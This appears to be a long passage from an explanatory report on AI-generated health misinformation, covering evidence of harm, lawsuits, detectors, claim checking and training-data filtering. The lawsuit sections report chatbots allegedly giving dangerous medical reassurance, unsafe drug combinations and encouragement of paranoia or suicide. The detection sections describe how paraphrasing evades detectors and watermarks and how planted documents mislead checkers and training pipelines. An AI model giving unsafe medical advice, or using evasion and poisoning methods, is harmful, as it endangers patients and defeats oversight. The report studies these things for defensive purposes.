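An AI label would be a poor guide to truth even if everyone noticed it and took it seriously, because it describes how a text was made. Suppose 400 of 1,000 health videos are machine-made, 600 are human-made, and half of each group are false. A viewer who distrusts every labelled video will reject 200 false videos and 200 true ones, and will still face 300 unlabelled false ones. The label is useful evidence only if machine-made videos are false more often than human-made ones, which Hallam's study didn't test. Human influencers publish a great deal of nutrition misinformation that wouldn't need an AI label.

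Incomplete labelling can also mislead. "Dr Camille Reyes" posts similar videos on YouTube, where they carry a label, and on Facebook, where they don't. A viewer who has learned to look for labels could reasonably take the Facebook doctor for a real person.

A warning about the claim itself would be more useful than one about its origin, but someone has to check the claim first. For the Whitmore channel alone, that meant reducing 2,276 claims to 456 and searching for 235 studies, most of which Sumter could not find.

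## What harm has been shown?

The "Dr. Claire Whitmore" channel had 7 million views in six months, but a view count can't show whether anyone stopped taking blood pressure tablets because of it. Before a false health text can injure someone, a person or program must produce it, and the reader must see it, believe it and act on it. Baydili and colleagues treat these steps and the injury itself as separate outcomes, and warn that evidence for one doesn't establish the next.

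The evidence that language models produce health misinformation is stronger than the evidence that it harms people. Audits clearly show that chatbots can produce it, and the audience sizes of AI-made accounts show that many people see it. Readers in experiments often trust it. Researchers know much less about what people then do, and the evidence of injury consists mostly of individual cases and lawsuits. Baydili and colleagues found little evidence linking AI-generated misinformation to lasting changes in behaviour or to clinical harm.

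A large audience can lead to few injuries or many. Suppose that a million people watch a video, 5% of them believe it, 1% of the believers act on it, and 1% of those who act are hurt. Five people would be hurt. If the last two shares were each ten times higher, 500 would be. Nobody has measured these shares for any of the accounts.

### From a false claim to a changed intention

The best-known experiment on this step, published in 2021, concerned covid-19 vaccines. In September 2020, Sahil Loomba, Heidi Larson and colleagues randomly assigned people in the UK and the US, where no vaccine was yet available, to see either misinformation or factual information about the vaccines. Among people who had said they would "definitely" accept a vaccine, misinformation lowered that intention by 6.2 percentage points in the UK and 6.4 in the US, compared with factual information. The plausible range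 was roughly 4 to 9 points in each country.

The experiment didn't use AI-written misinformation, so it can't show whether such posts would have a larger or smaller effect. Scientific-sounding posts were more strongly associated with a fall in intention, which is relevant to pseudo-expert text. But the posts also differed in content, so their tone may not explain the result.

Someone who moved from "definitely" to a weaker yes would count towards the six-point fall, so it doesn't mean that six more people in 100 went unvaccinated. In Imperial College London's *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine*, Larson cautions that the study can't replicate a real social media platform.

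Other experiments found less harm. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments in which a single true or false item about vaccination made no significant difference to people's willingness to have a covid vaccine. *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries* (Porter, Velez and Wood, 2023) reports tests on 10,600 people. Misinformation lowered the accuracy of their beliefs by 0.09 on a four-point scale, and corrections raised it by 0.16, but neither had a detectable effect on their intention to vaccinate.

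Loomba's participants each saw five posts, which may partly explain why the results differed from those of the single-item experiments. They also answered questions about a vaccine that didn't exist yet, so their opinions may have been easier to shift. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that misinformation has a small average effect on intentions.

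Evidence about actual vaccination is mostly correlational. *The Prevalence, Features, Influencing Factors, and Solutions for COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation*, a systematic review, found four studies that linked misinformation to lower uptake. That link could run in either direction, since people who already distrust vaccines are likely to both share false claims and skip vaccination.

### When people act on a false cancer cure

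A small average effect can hide severe harm to a few people, and cancer is the clearest example. Skyler Johnson and colleagues at Yale (2018) compared 280 patients who had chosen alternative medicine alone for a curable cancer with 560 similar patients who had conventional treatment. The hazard ratio was 2.50 (95% confidence interval 1.88 to 3.27), according to the abstract reproduced on theMednet, a website for doctors. This means that at any given time, surviving patients in the alternative group were dying at about two and a half times the rate of those who had conventional treatment. The ratio was 5.68 for breast cancer, 4.57 for colorectal cancer and 2.17 for lung cancer, though the first two estimates are imprecise.

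The National Cancer Institute describes the breast and colorectal cancer patients who chose alternative treatment as nearly five times as likely to die. This is slightly inaccurate because a hazard ratio compares death rates over time, not total deaths. If 20% of conventionally treated patients died within some period, a constant hazard ratio of 5 would mean that 67% of the alternative treatment group died, which is 3.4 times the share.

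Patients chose their own treatment, so other differences between the groups could have affected survival. According to Patient Care Online, those who chose alternative medicine tended to be younger, healthier and richer. Such people usually live longer, so if matching didn't fully remove these differences, they would make alternative medicine look safer than it was. Unrecorded differences could have biased the comparison in either direction.

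The study's bigger limitation as evidence about misinformation is that it recorded what treatment patients had, but not what they had read. Some may have believed an online claim, while others may have feared chemotherapy after watching a relative go through it. The study also predates ChatGPT. It shows how dangerous it is to replace cancer treatment with alternative medicine, but not how many people do so because of something they read.

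A newer and much larger study suggests that the danger comes largely from giving up conventional treatment. *Use of Complementary and Alternative Medicine in the Management of Breast Cancer* (Ayoade, Caturegli and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 2,157,219 women. Those who combined alternative and conventional treatment had higher mortality than those who had only conventional treatment, and were less likely to receive radiation or hormone-blocking therapy. If omitted treatment explains the difference, an article that recommends turmeric alongside a prescribed drug is much less dangerous than one that recommends it in place of the drug.

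### The bromide case

The best-known injury linked to a chatbot is a case of bromide poisoning. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who arrived at an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating, and after he tried to escape, the hospital placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold.

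For three months, a man replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide that he bought online. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the upper limit of the normal range. He developed psychosis, which improved over three weeks in hospital, and he was stable without medication two weeks after leaving.

The blood test leaves little doubt about what made him ill, but the chatbot's role is much less certain. His doctors never saw the conversation. He told them he had read in it that bromide can replace chloride, and they inferred from the timing that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. They thought the answer probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning.

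When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer also included bromide. It said that context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. The man could therefore have received a similar answer, but the test doesn't show what he asked, what warnings he saw, or whether ChatGPT ever suggested eating bromide. If the answer he received was about cleaning, it may have been entirely true. He had become interested in cutting out chloride after reading about the harms of salt, so the chatbot may have supplied a substitute without suggesting the diet.

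Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson responded by pointing to the company's terms, which say its services are not for diagnosing or treating health conditions and users shouldn't rely on the output as their only source.

### Lawsuits with the messages attached

Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (July 2026) quotes messages that GPT-4o allegedly sent to Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor with dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure. The bromide case lacks this kind of evidence. The lawsuit alleges that the chatbot advised Winters to stay in his recliner and avoid much movement, that it said his condition wouldn't count as serious until he had had at least 8 to 10 more episodes, and that he followed the advice.

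A couple of weeks later, on 13 July 2025, he asked about tenderness in his groin, and ChatGPT called it "not something dangerous". Within hours, blood clots in both lungs had nearly killed him. According to the complaint, his doctors said that immobility had probably caused the clots. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT at first told him to consult a healthcare provider, but did so less often as the conversations grew longer.

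These are one side's allegations, and his lawyers chose which of several hundred messages to quote. Even a complete transcript wouldn't show what Winters would have done without the chatbot. He had already seen several doctors who, the complaint says, largely dismissed his symptoms. In The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*, OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is not a doctor or a substitute for medical care, and that it is an oversimplification to treat chatbots as the whole explanation for people's medical decisions.

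The family of Samuel Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose, sued OpenAI in May. They allege that ChatGPT recommended a dangerous combination of drugs on the day of the overdose (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, 2026). OpenAI responded that Nelson had used an earlier version and that the company keeps improving how ChatGPT responds to people in distress (Çıtak, 2026).

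State governments have made broader claims. Florida sued OpenAI in June, alleging among other things that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave users dangerous medical advice (EPIC, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits. Iowa's complaint, like Florida's, alleges that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, and it also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged paranoia, violence and suicide (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

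OpenAI, quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. In the quoted reply, OpenAI doesn't directly address the medical allegation. The states are suing under consumer-protection laws, partly over whether OpenAI deceived its customers, so even if they win, the case might reveal little about how many people ChatGPT's medical advice has hurt.

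### Risky advice in real conversations

Individual cases can't show how often chatbots give dangerous advice. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) estimates this from the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who were paid to donate them. Of the 202,590 conversations, 15,555 were about health. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the safety of ChatGPT's responses from 1 to 7, and a conversation counted as high-risk if any response scored 3 or lower.

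In each country, between 20.6% and 26.3% of the health conversations were high-risk. The share was 8–12% for general health information but 33–48% for questions about symptoms and existing conditions. When Gemini, which judged the conversations, was also given what the user had revealed in earlier ones, the overall share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. Fitness advice, for example, seemed safe until the user's illnesses were taken into account. The failures included unsafe doses, missing warnings and not referring people to a professional, so a high-risk answer may not contain a false claim.

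Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe their scores as measures of risk, not of harm that occurred. No clinician rated the answers. A single bad response was enough to make a conversation count as high-risk, so longer conversations had more chances to be counted. The high-risk rate rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, although newer models do better on medical benchmarks. People may have brought harder problems to the newer models or talked to them for longer.

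Clinical trials could follow people long enough to see whether they are harmed. But Reiter (2026) observes in *AI in Healthcare* that most trials of harm from health chatbots use people pretending to be patients. One exception had 100 real patients use a Google system before an appointment. Even if nobody in a trial of that size were hurt, the true rate of injury could be as high as about 3%.

### Why nobody can count the injuries

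Menczer and three co-authors argue that chatbot advice leaves no trace comparable to the chart entry for a doctor's advice or the adverse-event report that a harmful drug can prompt. Only the company and the user can see the conversation, users have no channel for reporting harm, and independent researchers have no access to the companies' records. A person wrongly reassured by a chatbot may never connect its answer with a late diagnosis months afterwards. On social media, a reader may not know that a machine wrote the claim.

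Voluntary databases of AI incidents exist, but Reiter points out that most people have never heard of them. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* also notes that commercial chatbots lack independent safety testing and incident reporting. Without incident counts, safety organisations have to rely on judgement. eMarketer's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots* reports that ECRI, a nonprofit, ranked the misuse of chatbots as the top health technology hazard of 2026. That ranking reflects experts' views of the risk, not a count of injured patients.

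Menczer's group proposes giving users a legal right to obtain their own health conversations, which they could show to a doctor. Companies would disclose how their models handle health questions and which exchanges they flag internally. Harms would be reported through a system like the one for drugs, and independent researchers would have continuing access to the deployed chatbots in every language the chatbots serve. The group also wants companies to treat health questions as a separate, higher-stakes category, and lawmakers to extend malpractice liability to chatbots that give medical guidance. It recommends that platforms label AI-generated health content and not distribute it widely until experts have vetted it.

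The reporting system looks like the most useful of these proposals, because many reports together can reveal a pattern that no single doctor would notice. Vetting before distribution looks the least practical. The same article argues that health agencies can't feasibly check the millions of personalised variants that AI can produce.

Researchers and doctors can already see some conversations, because users can volunteer to share their histories. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella obtained the conversations they studied through ChatGPT's export feature. But their study did not track the users' health, and counting injuries would require linking conversations to medical records.

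Benefits can also go unrecorded. If a chatbot persuades someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, the hospital may record the heart attack but not the conversation. Doctors publish case reports about unusual poisonings, but few would publish one about a patient who followed a chatbot's sensible advice.

### What AI adds to existing harm

TechTarget's *Docs say medical misinformation is on the rise* (2026) reports that 48% of physicians in a Physicians Foundation survey named social media as the biggest driver of medical misinformation, while only 3% named AI chatbots. The share who said that misinformation influences their patients "a great deal" rose from 24% to 31% in a year.

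The survey doesn't fully support the article's statement that AI isn't driving the trend. About a third of the physicians said AI frequently contributes, and another 49% said it sometimes does. The categories also overlap, since a claim that a patient heard from an AI-generated monk on Instagram came from both AI and social media. Doctors know that a patient used a chatbot only if the patient mentions it, which the man with bromide poisoning didn't do at first.

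Much of this harm would have occurred without AI. Cancer patients were already choosing alternative medicine, and influencers were already selling supplements. An AI-made video adds harm only to the extent that it changes what people see or do. A video of a fake cardiologist may leave viewers no worse off if they would otherwise have heard the same false claim from a human influencer, but it may harm viewers who would otherwise have watched football. Nobody seems to have measured how often each happens.

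Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the effect of chatbots depends on what people would have done without them. He describes an experiment in which people explored US crime rates and vaccine safety using ChatGPT or a web search, while a control group did neither. Both ChatGPT and web search made people's beliefs more accurate than the control group's, with no detectable difference between the two. Comparisons with material written by experts gave mixed results, and the chatbot did worse in some. Most of these studies used models that are now old.

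Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. Menczer's group cites a 2024 experiment in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The group adds that a chatbot may be the only affordable source of medical advice for people who lack access to care or face a language barrier, though chatbots' weaker answers in languages other than English limit that benefit. Even poor advice can help. On Biomedical Odyssey, a Johns Hopkins blog, a doctor describes a patient who received an alarming and unwarranted recommendation from a chatbot about a mildly abnormal test result. The recommendation led the patient to look at the results and ask about them.

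A chatbot can help people on balance and still harm some of them. Suppose 1,000 people have a question about a supplement. If they all used a search engine, 150 would end up believing something false. If they all used a chatbot, 100 would, including 40 who would have found the right answer by searching. The chatbot would protect 90 people from being misled but mislead 40 others. Those 40 would have a real complaint, even though 50 fewer people were misled overall.

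The bromide case is weak evidence of harm that only AI could have caused. Doctors had already seen a return of bromide poisoning from supplements and sedatives, and the man might have found the same chemical substitution through a search engine. If the Winters complaint is accurate, a chatbot responded to each of a man's new symptoms for months, remembering his medical history and drawing on his faith as it did so. A web page about dizziness might have reassured him once, but it couldn't have responded to him in this way.

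## Can false health text be detected?

Nobody outside OpenAI could have checked the messages in the Winters complaint before he acted on them, but platforms, regulators and researchers can check health text that people publish. Some of the software they use estimates whether a machine wrote a text, and some estimates whether its claims are true. People often confuse these two tasks, but a program that does one perfectly can be useless at the other.

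### How software recognises machine-written text

Most statistical detectors run a language model over the text and record how probable each word is, given the words before it. Chatbots tend to produce likely words, so a text made up of unusually likely words probably came from a machine. Among newer statistical detectors, Fast-DetectGPT estimates how far a text's probability would drop if some of its words changed, and Binoculars compares the probabilities from two models. Other detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing.

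In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested nine detectors, each set to wrongly flag about 1% of unedited human texts. On one large collection, the detector Binoculars caught 74% of the machine-written texts, while the other eight caught between 21% and 69%.

Short texts are harder to classify. When Shill and Nandi cut the texts to 50 words, Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 72% to 32%. RADAR, a trained classifier, wrongly flagged 61% of the human-written texts at that length, though Binoculars performed about as well as it had on the longer texts. Many health posts on social media are 50 words or shorter.

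A watermark is a statistical pattern that whoever runs the model deliberately adds to its text. In a common design, the software uses a secret key to mark about half the vocabulary as "green" before choosing each token, then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. In 200 tokens of ordinary writing, about 100 will be green, with a standard deviation of 7. A watermarked text might have 130, which is more than four standard deviations above that average. A 40-token post with the same share would have 26 green tokens instead of 20, which is less than two standard deviations above chance, so short posts are harder to identify. Watermarks also can't identify text from models that don't add them, and someone who runs a downloaded model can leave the watermark out.

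### What rewriting does to detectors

Paraphrasing replaces the words that detectors and watermarks depend on. If someone replaces half the tokens in the watermarked text with unmarked ones, the expected number of green tokens falls from 130 to 115, which is about two standard deviations above chance. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025) reports that rewriting designed to avoid detection weakened all eight detectors in its tests, including two that look for watermarks.

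Ordinary rewriting has less consistent effects. In Shill and Nandi's tests, a single pass through an older paraphrasing program lowered Binoculars' detection rate only from 74% to 68%, but replacing some words with synonyms lowered it to 30%. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) found that light rewriting by a small language model made ChatGPT's text no harder to detect, apparently because the second model added patterns of its own. Heavier rewriting moved the scores towards the middle of the range, where the result is uncertain. *ARB* (2026) cites tests in which translating, summarising or paraphrasing ChatGPT's answers lowered trained detectors' accuracy by 12 to 13 points.

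Editing can also make human writing look machine-written. When Shill and Nandi made invisible changes to human documents, a detector that averages word probabilities flagged 98% of them in one collection and all of them in another. A simple clean-up of the text fixed this, but visible editing is harder to undo. They cite an earlier experiment in which light polishing by a language model raised the share of human texts that one detector wrongly flagged from 6.8% to 40.9%, and another in which detectors wrongly flagged more than 60% of essays by non-native English speakers. A nurse who writes a leaflet in her second language and asks a chatbot to correct her grammar could easily have it flagged. It isn't even clear whether a detector should flag a leaflet like this, where a person supplied the facts and a chatbot supplied some of the wording.

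### Why finding machine text doesn't find false text

Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would be a poor misinformation filter. In the Twitter quiz by Spitale and colleagues, such a detector would have flagged all of GPT-3's tweets, including the true ones, and passed every false tweet written by a person.

Detectors of AI-written text are more useful for investigating authors than for judging accuracy. If a site credits 300 articles to one cardiologist and a reliable detector flags nearly all of them, someone should check whether the cardiologist exists. The articles may still be accurate, and finding out requires checking their claims.

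### Checking a claim about pineapple juice

Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decide less, communicate more*, describe the usual way to automate claim checking. A program picks out a checkable claim, retrieves evidence, compares the two and gives a verdict with reasons. To see how well this method could work at best, they had five clinical experts compare the claims with the evidence and give the verdicts, using real Reddit posts.

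In a forum for people with cystic fibrosis, one writer had seen a claim that pineapple juice was good for sinus issues because it "helps with the inflammation", and asked whether anyone had tried it. Because the post is a question, the researchers first had to extract the claim that pineapple juice reduces sinus inflammation. They also noted whom the claim was about (people with cystic fibrosis), the treatment (the juice) and the expected result (less inflammation or fewer sinus problems).

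The next step is to find studies that match all three. For each claim in the study, a program retrieved ten summaries of randomised trials from a large database. The experts thought a trial of this juice in these patients was unlikely to exist. The closest matches would probably test something else, such as a pineapple supplement, or involve different patients, such as people with ordinary sinus infections.

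The experts then rated how relevant each trial was and whether it supported or refuted the claim. A trial of a supplement could only partly support the claim about juice, because a capsule may contain much more of the active substance than a glass does. If the search found nothing closer, a sound verdict would be that these trials don't test the claim, not that the claim is false. The verdict would include links to the nearest trials and an explanation of how they differ.

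### Where claim checking breaks

The writer of the pineapple post doesn't say how soon the juice should work. Joseph and colleagues consider the claim technically false if the writer meant within a few days, but say experts could still disagree about how much that matters. One expert might see a minor inaccuracy, because the juice may help slowly, and another a harmful promise of a quick fix.

Another writer said that herbs are "proven" to help with "regulating the cycle", and the experts couldn't agree on whether this meant milder symptoms or skipping periods. The writer was mainly worried that an ADHD drug seemed to stop working for part of each month. Checking the claim about herbs would not have addressed that worry, which the experts thought was based on a mistaken idea.

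True statements can also add up to a false impression. An advertisement for pineapple juice might read: "Pineapple contains bromelain. Bromelain has reduced inflammation in laboratory studies. Sinusitis is inflammation of the sinuses." A program that checks one sentence at a time would pass all three, although together they suggest that the juice treats sinusitis. The advertisement leaves out how much bromelain a glass contains, whether any of it reaches the sinuses, and the juice's sugar content, which matters to anyone with diabetes.

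Programs that search for evidence to check health claims often find the wrong evidence. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, Deka and Singh (2026) tested programs on 1,752 health claims, which the programs had to label as supported, contradicted or unaddressed by the evidence. The main score averages performance across the three labels, and 1 is perfect. Language models that gave only a label scored 0.33 from the claim alone, 0.65 when the researchers supplied the right evidence, and 0.34 with summaries retrieved from PubMed. When the researchers knew which paper a claim came from, that paper was among the top ten search results only 22% of the time.

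The PubMed summaries lowered the score of specialised medical classifiers from 0.55 to 0.39. The summaries helped with claims drawn from research papers but often led the systems to wrong answers on general public-health claims, which may depend on guidelines or news reports. Most of the systems were open models of modest size that searched only PubMed, so a leading model with full web search might do considerably better.

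Checking programs that search the web may find contaminated evidence. Wei and colleagues describe how planted or fabricated documents can lead a program to the wrong verdict, and note that researchers have studied this weakness much less than models' ability to generate falsehoods. This could happen even if nobody set out to attack a checker. A program that looked up bixonimania in 2025 could have found two preprints and a journal article that cited one of them, and counted them as three sources even though they all stemmed from the same hoax.

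The sources attached to a verdict need checking too. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) examined how well models support their clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. Depending on the model, the quotations fully supported between 33.8% and 79.0% of the claims, as judged by another language model. Quotations that gave no support were rare. More often, a quotation supported only part of the claim, as when a source reports that a supplement reduced swelling and the model adds that it shortens infections. A reader who follows the link will find a real source on the right subject and may not notice the added claim.

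*Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (2026), a small study of eight models and 17 claims about cause and effect, found that the models were good at recognising supported claims but often failed to reject unsupported ones. Failing to reject unsupported claims is the worse error for wellness text, because many wellness claims have no good evidence behind them.

### How well models judge health claims

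The largest of the recent tests is *Identification of Online Health Information Using Large Pretrained Language Models* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It tested whether four models could correctly label 2,708 health claims as true or false. The claims came from Tencent Fact Check, a Chinese site that refutes rumours. ChatGPT-4 was the most accurate, at 87.27%. Two Chinese models, Ernie Bot and iFLYTEK Spark, were within half a percentage point of it, and ChatGPT-3.5 reached 81.82%.

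However, 2,028 of the claims were false, so a program that answered "false" every time would have scored 74.9%. ChatGPT-4 made about half as many mistakes. Its real advantage may be smaller, because the site's verdicts were public and the models could have learned some of them in training.

All four models were wrong about the same 66 claims. If their mistakes had been unrelated, this should have happened about once. Taking a vote among several models will therefore miss many errors. The share of claims that all four got wrong was highest for food and infant nutrition (3.3%) and for nutrition science (2.9%), although these figures are based on only 18 and 11 such claims.

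Some of the answers counted as shared mistakes may be correct. The site rated "Rice washing water can be used for beauty" as false, and all four models classified it as true. The statement could mean that people use the water this way, which they do, or that it improves their skin.

Rose, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Using artificial intelligence (AI) to assess the prevalence of false or misleading...*, downloaded the websites of practitioners on a voluntary British register, the Complementary and Natural Healthcare Council. They limited the study to 12 therapies that they considered pseudoscientific, such as reflexology and reiki. GPT-4 processed 11,771 pages and flagged 23,307 health claims as unsupported by science, copying out each claim and giving a reason. It flagged at least one claim on 704 of the 725 relevant sites (97%).

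One of the flagged claims was that a foot bath called Aqua Detox sends millions of ions into the body through the feet. Another was a patient's story about a knee problem that cleared up after three acupuncture sessions. The story may be true, but GPT-4 flagged it for what it implied about acupuncture, which a checker limited to false sentences would have missed.

Four of the five authors checked the results by reading 23 relevant pages themselves. They upheld 34 of the 36 claims that GPT-4 had flagged on those pages. The human readers each found between 30 and 48 claims that held up in the same review, with an average of 39.5. Rose and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 performed about as well as a person and missed very little. But one reader found 48 valid claims, so GPT-4 must have missed at least 14, unless that reader counted smaller pieces of text as separate claims.

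The 97% figure covers only therapies chosen because they lack good evidence, so it doesn't apply to health websites in general. It does suggest that a regulator could feasibly read every site on its register. In its *Targeted Review* (2025), the Professional Standards Authority, which accredits the register, recommended a more sustainable way of managing misleading advertising.

Videos add another difficulty, because a checker must find the doubtful claim before judging it. For *RELIANCE* (2026), Balloli, Chi and colleagues took the top six TikTok results for each of 56 questions about pregnancy and the months around it. Clinicians labelled 409 statements from the 336 videos. About 70% of the statements were accurate, but only 59% of the videos were, since one inaccurate statement can make a whole video count as inaccurate. Videos with more views or likes were no more reliable.

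The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, correctly judged 84.2% of the videos, well above the roughly 59% that a program would have scored by calling every video accurate. Most of the other models did much worse on whole videos than on single statements, typically by about 15 points. A user who asks about one sentence should therefore get a better answer than one who pastes in a transcript and asks whether anything is wrong with it.

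Balloli and colleagues also tried three ready-made safety filters, which are designed to detect prohibited content, not false claims. One classified the question "How much kicking should a pregnant woman feel?" as violence.

Nearly all of this research is in a few major languages. Farid, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Health Misinformation in Low-Resource Languages*, cite a review of 43 papers on detecting health misinformation, 72% of which studied only English. They took the transcripts of 286 videos originally collected for research on mental health misinformation, translated them into Bangla, and tested small models that could run offline on cheap equipment.

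Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, did best. About 81% of the items it picked out were correct, but it found only 53% of those that the human expert had marked. Performance also varied widely between videos. The paper sometimes describes these scores as measuring how well the models extract health claims and sometimes as measuring how well they detect misinformation, though extracting claims is much easier. Phi-4 found a larger share of the marked items in the Bangla transcripts than in the English originals (53% against 31%). The paper doesn't explain why. The Bangla transcripts were translated from English speech, so the test can't show how the models would handle the way Bangla speakers talk about their health.

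### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector that scores well can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. If 500 of 10,000 posts are false, a detector that catches 90% of the false posts and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag 450 false posts and 950 others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False posts | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Other posts | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,400 | 8,600 | 10,000 |

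Only 450 of the 1,400 flags are right, or about 32%. The detector is 90% accurate overall, yet a program that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate. If p is the share of posts that are false, c the share of false posts that the detector catches, and f the share of other posts that it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are right is

cp / (cp + f(1 − p))

The result depends heavily on p, the share of posts that are false. If 30% were false, as with the statements in *RELIANCE*, 79% of the same detector's flags would be correct. If 1% were false, 8% of its flags would be correct. This helps explain why so few of GPT-4's flags on the British therapy sites were wrong, since the researchers had chosen sites where misleading claims were common. A regulator who ran the same program on hospital websites should expect a much larger share of false alarms.

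Reducing false flags helps much more than catching the last few false posts. If a detector caught all 500 false posts but made just as many false flags, only 34% of its flags would be correct. If it caught 450 but wrongly flagged just 1% of the accurate posts, 83% would be correct.

When only 32% of the posts a detector flags are false, its usefulness depends on what the platform does with them. Deleting them all automatically would remove 950 legitimate posts, probably including some by doctors and patients. If reviewers checked the flagged posts instead, they would read 1,400 posts rather than 10,000 and still see 90% of the false ones.

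A second program could check the flags before anyone reads them. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, it would keep 405 of the false posts and 95 of the others. Two language models would probably do worse, because all four of Tan's models got the same 66 claims wrong. A person is more likely than a second model to make different mistakes from the first.

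### Who decides what counts as false?

The pineapple claim could receive three different verdicts even if everyone agreed on the facts. Tan and colleagues allowed only the labels "true" and "false". Deka and Singh would call the claim unaddressed if no study had tested it. In *RELIANCE*, clinicians counted a statement as inaccurate if scientific evidence didn't support it or if it wasn't part of standard practice, so a lack of evidence could be enough for them to call the claim inaccurate.

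British advertising rules also put the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim. In *Advertising complementary and alternative medicines and therapies*, the Advertising Standards Authority tells practitioners to hold robust clinical evidence for any claim that a therapy works. This rule is sensible for sellers, who profit from the claim and can choose not to make it, but it would be much too strict for a patient on a forum who wonders whether a juice might help. A platform that applied one standard to both would either be too lenient with sellers or stop patients from raising such questions.

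Experts who share a standard can still disagree. In the last round of Joseph and colleagues' study, five experts judged the same five claims from the same evidence. Their agreement on the verdicts, measured by kappa, was 0.124, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This figure makes their agreement look worse than it was, because all five chose "no relevant abstracts" for three of the claims, and kappa gives little weight to agreement on a label that nearly everyone uses. They disagreed about the other two claims, for which at least one expert saw relevant evidence. Five claims are too few to show how often this would happen, but a verdict would be most useful for claims like those two.

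The clinicians in *RELIANCE* agreed on accuracy about 83% of the time, but they had only two labels, and the researchers kept a statement only if at least two clinicians agreed on it. In Deka and Singh's study, two master's students in biotechnology rated 100 answers, and their agreement on whether the verdict was correct had a kappa of only 0.265. Human review is a weak safeguard if another reviewer would often have decided differently.

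Experts often agree more about the reasons for a verdict than about the verdict itself. The five who disagreed on verdicts had often given similar explanations, and in discussion they often accepted each other's explanations as valid. Instead of a single score, a review system could publish a short explanation with its sources and note where experts differ. Wei and colleagues also recommend human review that others can audit, which would help expose manipulated evidence as well as honest mistakes.

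Verdicts also need dates, because the evidence can change. Tan and colleagues give "COVID-19 is a self-limiting disease" as an example of a claim that nobody can judge without current research. A model trained on older text, or a platform that matches new posts against past rulings, may keep applying an old verdict. If the reviewer has recorded the date and the evidence, someone else can reassess the claim when a new clinical trial appears.

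Reviewers with limited time could start with the claims that might hurt someone. *RELIANCE* labels harm separately from accuracy and found about half as many harmful statements as inaccurate ones. For example, "You should eat vegetables to make your baby smarter" is inaccurate but harmless. The clinicians rated a promise that a "fertility cocktail" will improve fertility as both inaccurate and harmful, perhaps because it could delay treatment. Sorting by harm also makes it less urgent to settle whether a harmless exaggeration counts as false.

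Joseph and colleagues would replace the single verdict with a conversation. The program would ask the person what they meant, tell them if there was no good evidence, and decline to give a verdict if it couldn't find a related question that research has answered. This would be slower than flagging posts, and it can't work on an advertisement whose author doesn't want to reply. But the person who asked about pineapple juice could say which sinus problem they had and how soon they hoped for relief.

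## Can a model be kept from producing false health claims?

Asking people what they meant by a claim, as Joseph and colleagues suggest, works only after the claim has been made. Companies that build chatbots can act earlier by choosing the text for pretraining and the examples for fine-tuning, and by checking an answer before the user sees it. All of these measures can also make a chatbot worse at giving sound advice, so developers can't simply apply them at full strength.

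### Filtering the training text

The easiest way to filter training data is to drop every page from Natural News and similar sites before pretraining. This also removes their harmless articles, which is a small loss. However, it misses false pages on reputable sites. The bixonimania hoax included preprints, which such a filter would probably let through along with genuine research. According to NYU Langone, Alber and Oermann's team showed that an attacker could also hide false articles in a website's code, where visitors wouldn't see them but the software that collects training text might.

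A quality classifier is a small model that scores each page by how closely its text resembles pages that somebody has rated highly. It is good at removing spam and garbled text, but it doesn't look up the trial that a page cites. A well-written article on liver cleansing, with a plausible mechanism and a list of references, has most of the features that earn a high score, while a blunt correction on a forum may have none of them. To remove the article for being false, the classifier would have to assess its claims, and it would then make the same mistakes as the claim checkers that researchers have tested on social media posts.

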